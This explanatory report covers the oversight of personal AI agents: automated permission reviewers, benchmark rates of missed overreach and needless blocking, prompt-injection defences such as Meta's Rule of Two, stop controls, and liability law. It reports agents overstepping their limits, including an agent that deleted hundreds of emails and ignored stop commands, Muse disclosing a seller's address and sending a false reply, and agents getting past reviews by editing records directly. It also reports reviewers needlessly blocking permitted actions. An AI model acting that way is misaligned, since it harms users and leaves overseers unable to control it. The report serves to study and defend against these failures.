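The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and withholds the contents of web pages and files because they may contain prompt injections. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

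A similar reviewer would probably let the agent do the six low-risk steps of the York job. The payment is harder to predict. The reviewer might consider both the payment and the email to Tom authorised, because the user said "Book me a hotel". Under Anthropic's stricter instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user agrees, so the user would need to approve the particular hotel and its price.

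| Step | Confined area | Fixed rules | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Search for hotels | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Fill in the form | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Pay | Prompt | Prompt | Depends on how it reads the request |
| Read the confirmation | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Add the calendar entry | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
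| Look up Tom's address | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Send the message | Prompt | Prompt | Depends on how it reads the request |
| Prompts left | 4 | 2 | 0 to 2 |

A product can combine all three, with a fixed "ask" rule for payments and messages so that those prompts don't depend on a model's interpretation.

A reviewer can also have a much narrower job. In a design by Shimizu and colleagues, a second, cheaper model receives only the shopper's main concern and the product information. If the information does not show that the product meets the concern, the agent must ask the shopper before buying it. For example, the agent would ask a guest who wants a quiet room before booking a hotel whose page doesn't mention noise, even if the price and dates were right.

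### Missed overreach and needless blocking

A reviewer can allow an action that it should have stopped (missed overreach) or stop one that the user had permitted (needless blocking). In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test, AmPermBench, to count both errors in Claude Code. It has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files and old branches (separate lines of work on a program's code). Some requests name the exact target, while others are as vague as "those stale items could use attention". Each request has a fixed list of what the agent may act on.

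The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 160 of them went to the reviewer:

| | Reviewer allowed it | Reviewer blocked it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action outside the permitted list | 64 (missed overreach) | 27 | 91 |
| Action within the permitted list | 47 | 22 (needless blocking) | 69 |

The reviewer blocked about 30% of the forbidden actions that it checked and 32% of the permitted ones, so a block was almost no indication that an action was forbidden.

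The other 93 actions were file changes that skipped the review, and 51 of them were overreach. Usually the command the agent expected to use was missing, so it edited the underlying records directly. Ji and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate evasion. With these changes included, 81% of the overreach went through. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with the reviewer and 29.7% without any permission checks.

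Anthropic's own test of the reviewer, which used 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work and 52 real cases of overreach, produced far better results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated AmPermBench in November with newer versions of three products.

| Test | Overreach allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
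|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code, ordinary work | About 9 of 52 (17%) | About 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) |
| Ji and colleagues, Claude Code | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These rates come from different kinds of work, so they don't contradict each other. AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which ordinary work rarely does. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

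### Why reviewers miss overreach

The main cause in AmPermBench was missing information. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one example, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments but didn't say whose. The agent chose some of another person's files, and the reviewer approved the deletion. The same could happen if a user said "cancel the old York booking" and the account also contained a York booking for the user's parents.

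Using a more capable model as the reviewer did not solve this. Misses on the same actions rose from 77 to 82 of 84 in Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on any case that reached the second stage, and the product blocks an action when the model refuses. Needless blocks in another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

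Yang and colleagues got much better results by adding one sentence to the request that stated whose files the agent could delete and where. The three reviewers' miss rates on the 143 recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and needless blocking fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the 128 tasks with these limits stated, none attempted anything out of scope in 384 runs.

The limits came from the test's answer key, so they were complete, but a real user will forget some. Still, the method is easy to use. In the York request, the user could specify a Friday arrival, a refundable room, a total under $400 and no messages to anyone but Tom.

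A reviewer also needs to know what an action refers to. For example, a request to cancel reservation 48213 does not show whose reservation it is. When the limits were stated, giving reviewers the results of the agent's earlier calls reduced misses from 9% to 2% across a range of models. Anthropic withholds these results from its reviewer to protect it from prompt injection. Yang and colleagues did not test hostile text in the reviewer's input, so they can't show whether the gain outweighs the added exposure.

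Codex's reviewer, which rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky it is, made another kind of error. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A reviewer like this might allow $12 of travel insurance that nobody requested. Small charges are a common form of overreach in errands, so a personal agent's reviewer should treat a lack of permission as a reason to ask, even when little money is at stake.

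### Meta's Rule of Two

Missing limits explain mistakes by a well-meaning agent. Prompt injection is a different problem, because someone else is trying to control what the agent does. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a design rule for as long as software can't reliably detect and refuse such text. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs. In the York job, these include hotel pages and incoming email.
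- It can access sensitive systems or private data, such as the mailbox, the calendar and the payment card.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world, for instance by paying the hotel or writing to Tom.

The rule works because a serious attack needs all three. If the agent reads only trusted text, a stranger can't give it instructions. If it has no private data or sensitive accounts, an attacker has little to steal or damage. If it can't act or communicate, a manipulated agent can't pass on what it has read. Meta says it drew on a similar rule for the Chromium browser and on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta".

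The York job has all three properties. Meta says an agent in such cases should not run on its own and needs at least human approval "or another reliable means of validation". Its travel assistant example is very close to the York job. The assistant reads the web and has the customer's private information, so a person confirms every reservation or deposit, and the assistant may open only web addresses from trusted sources.

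The agent could also work in two stages, first searching for hotels without access to the user's accounts, then losing outside communication before it opens private data. Meta allows such a one-way change within a session. This would work for choosing a hotel that fits around the user's appointments, but somebody would still have to approve the booking.

Meta doesn't specify how reliable "another reliable means" must be. In 2025 it preferred ordinary software limits and human approval. It also planned to research oversight agents for background work, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Muse's Sentinel is one such agent.

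Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test agents with and without an automated reviewer. In July 2026, the firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, in which a successful attack would lead to harm such as fraud or leaked data. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the reviewer on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against its latest models without the reviewer, so the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all of this result. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automated review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83% (42 of 720). That remaining rate, about one in 17, would be too high for an agent that can spend money. OpenAI has since changed its reviewer.

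Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two does not protect against the agent's own mistakes. An agent that follows the rule can still book the wrong weekend, and the user can confirm the booking without reading it.

### Keeping the agent out of the approval process

The controlling software should send approval requests directly to the user, not through the agent. An agent that writes the request can repeat its own mistakes there, just as it can in a summary. If the agent also reports the user's answer, the software has no independent evidence that the user approved, and a prompt injection could make the agent report an approval the user never gave.

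The controlling software should therefore build the prompt from the exact action awaiting approval, show the prompt outside the conversation, and receive the user's answer directly. It should then release only that action. Claude Code's confinement partly follows this pattern. Anthropic explains that when the agent tries to reach a new internet address, the program that asks the user runs outside the confined area.

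For a personal agent, this also affects where the prompt should appear. An approval request shouldn't go to a mailbox that the agent manages or appear as a button in a browser that it operates. A notification from the agent's app is safer, as long as the agent can't answer notifications. For payments, customers can already use the bank's own app, which shows the amount and the recipient as the bank received them.

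### Whether the user still decides

Critics of automated review object that users may not know which decisions they have given up, as when Claude created an email draft despite the "Needs approval" setting. Michael and Roesner see a general trade-off, in which automatically granting permissions reduces prompts but also reduces transparency and control.

The most detailed case for keeping people in charge is *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a May 2026 survey of 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plug-ins. Of the 21 products, 15 used approval prompts, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules. The survey found none that used a model to check whether each action served the user's request, and took this as a sign that companies had learned to rely on people.

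That argument is outdated. On 25 March 2026, before the survey's April cut-off, Anthropic announced a reviewer for Claude Code that checks actions against the user's request.

The survey's other arguments depend less on what companies sell. One is that a reviewer built on a language model can be manipulated in the same ways as the agent it checks. Another is that some decisions depend on facts the user never mentioned, which no model can supply, however capable. The 132 unstated limits in AmPermBench strongly support the second argument. The survey suggests looking for such gaps and asking the user about them before the job starts, while they are still thinking about the task.

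Defenders of automated review compare it with how people actually use approval prompts. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused only 143 of the planted dangerous commands, while Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937. The testers refused only six of the commands that the reviewer allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He prefers confinement,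 which keeps agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Approval prompts don't guarantee that the user decides, either. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings indicate. It recommends measuring how long people take to respond, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted errors, which the system blocks from taking effect. A company could use the same errors to compare its automated reviewer with its users.

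### Which results apply to errands

Automated review now affects people who don't write software. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make automated review the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its subscription plans. The company's safety figures, though, cover only Claude Code.

The result with 1,053 testers probably applies to actions that look dangerous whatever the user wants, such as sending a whole mailbox to a stranger. It is much weaker evidence about mistakes that look like ordinary errands, such as booking a room for the wrong date or messaging the wrong Tom. The errors in AmPermBench are more like these mistakes because they depend on what the user meant. But its requests are unusually ambiguous, so its miss rates are probably higher than they would be for typical shopping and travel requests.

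Yan's experiment used everyday tasks, and showing people fewer prompts under automated review did not make them more careful with the ones that remained. Fewer prompts may still help over months of use, when fatigue has time to build up.

Decisions that depend on personal preferences are harder to automate than those that involve obvious dangers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a system called AutoPermissions that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That is accurate enough to suggest a setting for the user to confirm, but about one prediction in seven is wrong, which is too many for sending passport details or paying for a non-refundable room.

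## Stopping the agent, reversing its actions and deciding who pays

Automated reviewers and tired users both miss some mistakes, so users also need to know what to do after one happens. That usually means stopping the agent, cutting off its access, reading the log, undoing what is still reversible, telling anyone affected, and then trying to recover any money lost. Some of these steps have short deadlines, and an agent that is still running can make the other steps harder.

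### The inbox agent that did not stop

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems behave as people intend. On 23 February 2026, she asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Waxell's *Why AI Agents Bypass Human Approval*, an article from a software vendor, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone. According to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*, she had to scramble to stop it, and she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

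Yue wrote on X that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw condensed the conversation to make room for more, and her instruction to wait was lost. She stopped the agent by running to the computer it was working on.

| Stage | What happened | Where supervision failed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier weeks | The agent handles a test inbox without trouble | The test was too small to reveal the problem |
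| The request | Yue tells the agent to suggest deletions and wait | The agent could already delete, so only a sentence held it back |
| During the job | OpenClaw condenses the conversation and loses the sentence | No separate software enforced the limit |
| The deletions | Yue sends stop commands from her phone | The commands were only more text for the agent |
| The end | Yue stops the agent at the computer | The control that worked was in another room |

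A typed "stop" is an unreliable control because it passes through the model that is making the mistake. Depending on the product, the message may wait until the current run ends, and the model may then misread or ignore it. A dependable stop button acts on the program that carries out the model's requests. Once that program stops carrying them out, the agent can't delete another email, whatever the model writes next. The button still can't recall a request that has already reached the mailbox or a hotel.

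Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so users can't stop it by shutting down their own computer. It can also run several helper agents at once and schedule jobs for later, as Sheasha describes. Someone who halts one conversation should therefore check Muse's list of planned actions for anything still waiting to run.

### Cutting off access

Revoking access is the best backup when an agent won't stop, and the surest place to do it is usually the service the agent is using. For example, if the user removes the agent in their email provider's security settings, the provider will refuse the agent's next request even if the agent's software is malfunctioning. An agent that logged in through a browser may still have an open session, so the user should also sign out of all devices and change the password. For payments, many banks let customers freeze a card in the banking app, although a freeze may not stop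 a payment the bank has already approved.

An agent stopped partway through the York job could leave a room booked but nothing in the calendar. That would be a minor nuisance compared with an agent that keeps sending messages.

Revoking an agent's access doesn't erase what it has already read. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto warns that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the whole transaction history almost instantly, and that there is "no taking back" data it has seen. Users of OpenAI's Dots agents can turn off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but they have to make a separate request to delete information the agent has already received.

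### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September 2026. He was selling a computer keyboard. Muse agreed to a price that Robb considered too low, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup while he was out. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times of these events from Muse's later message telling Robb what had happened.

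| Time | What happened | Where supervision failed |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Robb gives Muse his building's address as a pickup point and chooses "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages | Robb doesn't realise that this covers replies containing the address |
| During the sale | Muse accepts the offer and sends the address | No prompt asks Robb to approve the price or the visit |
| About 9:15 p.m. | The buyer arrives and sends several messages | By Robb's account, Muse does not alert him |
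| 9:27 p.m. | Muse replies "Yep I'm here!" | Muse doesn't check whether Robb is at home |
| 9:38 p.m. | The buyer leaves, and gives Robb a negative rating | Robb still doesn't know about the visit |
| Late that night | Muse tells Robb, and says it has apologised to the buyer from his account | Robb learns of the problem too late, and Muse has sent another message in his name |

The setup details come from EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), published three weeks after the first reports.

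Reports also differ on how new Muse was at the time. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote on 28 September that Meta had launched it "a few days" before. Meta's own post by Sheasha, dated 8 September, begins "Today we launched Muse", which settles the US launch date. Muse became available in Canada on 18 September, according to Blake (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*, so Robb had been able to use it for ten days at most when the story broke.

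David Singleton, an executive at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote that when Meta investigated reports like Robb's, it consistently found that Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer had turned up. Sood pointed out that Singleton was describing other cases, and that the screenshots could not show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

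Both men may have been right. According to EconoTimes, Robb reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that his "Allow Always" choice covered a reply template containing the address. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. Meta concluded there had been "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb said the company planned to make the permission prompt clearer. EconoTimes gives no source for most of these details, but it attributes the explanation about the template to Robb, who had little reason to invent something that weakened his complaint.

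On this account, Muse stayed within its permission, but the permission was badly designed. The category "Marketplace messages" is defined by the tool, so it covers both "Yes, it's still available" and an invitation for a stranger to come to the seller's home. Muse is supposed to ask before it sends an email, but a reply that fixes a price and a meeting place can matter more than most emails. A safer prompt would have let Robb allow answers to questions while still requiring his approval for any price, address or appointment.

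Robb then told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. That was sensible, but Yue's agent lost a similar instruction. Replacing "Allow Always" with a prompt for each message would protect him better, although he would have to answer far more questions.

### Finding out what the agent did

Muse's late-night message was useful because it included the times and an admission that the "Yep I'm here!" reply was wrong. But Robb understood the permission only after going through the activity with Meta. An agent's summary can therefore be accurate and still leave out the cause. A good log should contain the exact text of each message, the recipient, the time, and the permission that allowed it.

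Users should also compare the log with records the agent didn't write, such as the Marketplace conversation, the sent-mail folder, the hotel's confirmation and the card statement. They can do this after disconnecting the agent, since other services keep those records. It is worth saving a copy of the log before deleting the agent's account, because the log may be harder to recover afterward and a seller or bank may ask for it.

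Suppose the agent in the York job booked Saturday to Monday instead of Friday to Sunday, and told Tom to come on Saturday evening. The log should show whether the agent misread the request, the website changed the dates, or the user approved a form with the wrong dates. The cause affects who might refund the room and whether the user should distrust other bookings the agent made that week.

### What can be undone, and how quickly

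How long the user has depends more on the service than on the agent.

| Action | Time to undo it | What the user may not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Order for goods | Often until the seller ships it. In Britain and the EU, also 14 days from delivery for most online purchases. In the US, whatever the seller's return policy allows | Return postage, fresh food, made-to-order items |
| Flight to, from or within the US, booked with the airline | 24 hours, if the flight is at least a week away and the airline offers free cancellation instead of a free 24-hour hold | Most of the price of a non-refundable fare after that |
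| Hotel room | Until the deadline in the booking terms | The full price of a non-refundable room |
| Email sent from Gmail's own screen | 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the setting | Anything the recipient has read or acted on |
| WhatsApp message | About two days | The same, since the recipient may have read it |
| Email moved to Gmail's bin | 30 days | Usually everything after that |

Hotel bookings are unusually hard to reverse. The 14-day right to cancel in British and EU law excludes accommodation for specific dates, because a hotel may not be able to resell a room cancelled at the last minute. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's three-day "cooling-off" rule covers certain sales at people's homes and temporary locations, but not online purchases. The user with the wrong weekend in York therefore has to rely on the booking terms or the hotel's goodwill. Calling early gives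 the hotel a better chance of reselling the room, and the hotel may agree to move the dates even if it won't give a refund.

An agent can also lack safeguards that a person would have. Gmail's "undo" button works by delaying a message before it leaves, but an email that an agent sends through a connector may go out immediately. An agent may also delete an email permanently without first moving it to the bin, because Google gives software a separate command for each. Google also offers a level of access that allows reading, sending and binning mail but not permanent deletion, and a connector for errands has little need for more.

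The user should reverse the most urgent actions first, since following the order in which the agent took them would waste time. In the York job, that means starting with a message to Tom, because he may be about to buy a train ticket and a correction takes one minute. The hotel comes next, and the calendar entry can wait.

### When the agent's order binds the user

In the United States, a user probably can't get out of a hotel booking by arguing that the agent chose the dates. The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each action, which describes a personal agent fairly well.

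Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they agreed. An electronic agent and a person can too. The Act leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law. Its official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning about Perplexity's Assistant, though it was interpreting an anti-hacking law, not deciding who owed whom money.

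An employer is sometimes not bound when a human assistant exceeds instructions, because that depends on what authority the assistant had or appeared to have. If an AI agent is only a tool, it has no authority of its own to exceed, so the user can't make the same argument. The comments to the 1999 Act discuss the possibility of programs that learn and act autonomously, and they leave room for courts to adapt the definition. A court could one day treat a hallucinated purchase differently from a mistyped one, but users can't rely on that.

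Section 10 offers a way out of some mistakes. A person who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can cancel its effect, on four conditions:

1. The electronic agent gave the person no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
2. The person promptly notifies the other side after learning of it.
3. The person takes reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or destroys it if the other side asks.
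4. The person has not used it or benefited from it.

Section 10's special rule is a poor fit for a booking made for the wrong weekend. The individual must have made the error in dealing with the hotel's system, but here the user's own agent made it. Most booking sites also show a review page before payment, which is an opportunity to correct the dates even if the agent went straight past it. If the rule doesn't apply, the user has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. American courts may release someone from a contract over a one-sided mistake if the other party had reason to know about it, or if enforcement would be unconscionable. A hotel has no reason to suspect that a guest who books Saturday wanted Friday, though it might well suspect a mistake if an agent booked forty rooms for one person.

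Section 10 is more useful to the other party to a sale. Suppose a buyer offering Muse money for a keyboard types $500 instead of $50, and Muse accepts at once without giving him a chance to correct the figure. The buyer can cancel if he acts promptly and hasn't used the keyboard. The Act protects people who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's machine, but it leaves the machine's owner mostly responsible for what it does. Ontario law would govern Robb's own sale, and the province has a similar electronic commerce statute.

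### Disputing the payment

Banks and card companies refund many payments that a customer did not authorise. For American bank accounts and debit cards, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, determines whether this protection applies when an agent misuses access that a user gave it. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody else starts without actual authority and that brings the customer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card or login, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. Under the official commentary, a customer who gives access to a relative or co-worker, for example, is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given.

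The rule mentions people, not AI agents, but either way of applying it to an agent is bad for the user. If the agent is a tool, the user made the payment. If the agent's maker counts as the other person, the user gave the maker the means to pay. The exception still helps a user who notifies the bank, but disconnecting the agent in its own app doesn't notify the bank. A user who has lost control of an agent should also tell the bank and keep a record of the notice.

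Credit cards give somewhat better protection. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. Cardholders can also dispute billing errors, including charges for goods or services that the seller did not deliver as agreed, if they write to the card company within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. This right helps a user whose hotel has no room when they arrive, but not one whose hotel provides the Saturday room the agent ordered.

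| What went wrong in the York job | Debit card or bank account | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent booked the wrong night | Probably authorised, so the user pays | Probably authorised, so the user pays |
| The agent added insurance nobody requested | The user is probably liable, and should ask the seller to cancel | Open to argument, since the agent may have had apparent authority |
| The hotel had no room | The card network's own dispute rules may help | The user can dispute a billing error |
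| A criminal tricked the agent into revealing the card number and used it | Normally unauthorised, with limited liability if the user reports it in time | Unauthorised, with liability of at most $50 |
| The agent paid again after the user disconnected it | Stronger claim if the user had also told the bank | Depends on whether the agent still appeared to have authority |

British law leads to similar results. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but a payment within limits that the customer agreed to is hard to call unauthorised. For a purchase costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the credit card company liable alongside a seller who breaks the contract or misrepresents the product. It does not cover failings by the buyer's agent.

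Payment wallets can fill part of the gap. Meta says that Muse is the first AI agent covered by the purchase protections of Stripe's Link, which include lost or damaged items, price drops and free returns on eligible purchases. Free returns would help if the agent ordered a keyboard in the wrong colour, but Meta's list does not mention hotel rooms booked for the wrong date.

The card companies are competing to set standards for purchases by agents. Forkast names Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's "Verifiable Intent" and American Express's ACE. Better records of what a user authorised would help settle disputes, though not always in the user's favour. If a user asked for a hotel room on Friday and the agent booked Saturday, a signed record of the request would support the user, but if the user had approved a form that said Saturday, the record of that approval would support the hotel.

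The agent's maker may also have to compensate the user. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows claims for injury, damaged property, and the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. Someone whose defective agent deleted family photographs might have a claim if the loss cost them money and they couldn't restore the files. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a hotel room the agent booked by mistake.

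### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers much of what Yue needed. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt.

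An ordinary shopping or booking agent is not a high-risk system under the Act, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it. The high-risk category covers certain safety components and regulated products, and listed uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and credit scoring. Buying groceries and reserving hotels are not on the list. Classification depends on a system's purpose, so a company that sold the same agent for screening job applicants would face different duties. Similarly, the credit scoring category covers a bank's system that scores a loan applicant, but not an agent that fills in the application for its user.

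The Act puts few duties on the private user either, because its definition of a "deployer" leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. But it encourages companies to adopt the high-risk requirements voluntarily. The stop button would be a good requirement to start with, since it needs no attention from the user until something goes wrong.

It is reasonable to apply lighter rules to the purchase of a $12 insurance policy than to a system that helps decide who gets a job. The case for lighter rules is weaker when an agent can reach a person's mailbox, bank card and home address all at once, and the Act's list of uses has no entry for that combination.

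### The people at the other end

Robb's buyer drove for half an hour and left angry and without a keyboard, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way*. He had no approval prompt, no log and no way to stop Muse. When he messaged from outside the building, he got a false answer that kept him waiting another eleven minutes. The published accounts don't indicate that Muse told him he was dealing with software, and the replies and the apology came from Robb's account.

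Robb was also at risk because a stranger knew where he lived and had reason to be annoyed with him. He said his building has security. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Robb and the buyer eventually made amends.

Disclosure laws partly cover agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Meta advertises that Muse can negotiate on a user's behalf, so the duty plausibly extends to the person it negotiates with. Since 2019, California has banned using undisclosed bots to mislead people into a sale, but its law defines a bot as an account that is almost entirely automated. A personal account that its owner uses most days and an agent uses the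 rest may not qualify.

It is harder for businesses to blame their software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because its chatbot had misinformed him about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company and its customer. If a private seller's agent sends a stranger on a wasted trip, the stranger is unlikely to sue over the cost of petrol and so, in practice, bears the loss.

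Other people may also appear in an agent's memory without knowing it. In its launch statement, Meta promotes Muse's ability to remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations. The user can tell Muse to forget such details, but a friend who doesn't know that Muse has them is unlikely to ask for this. Once the agent can search the user's mailbox, the same applies to Tom's address and every email he has sent the user.

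Users can do a lot about this without waiting for the law. The message to Tom could begin, "My AI agent is writing this for me", and give a phone number so he can check the plan before buying a ticket. If something goes wrong, the user should correct it personally, preferably by phone, because an agent that manages the mailbox might also answer Tom's reply.
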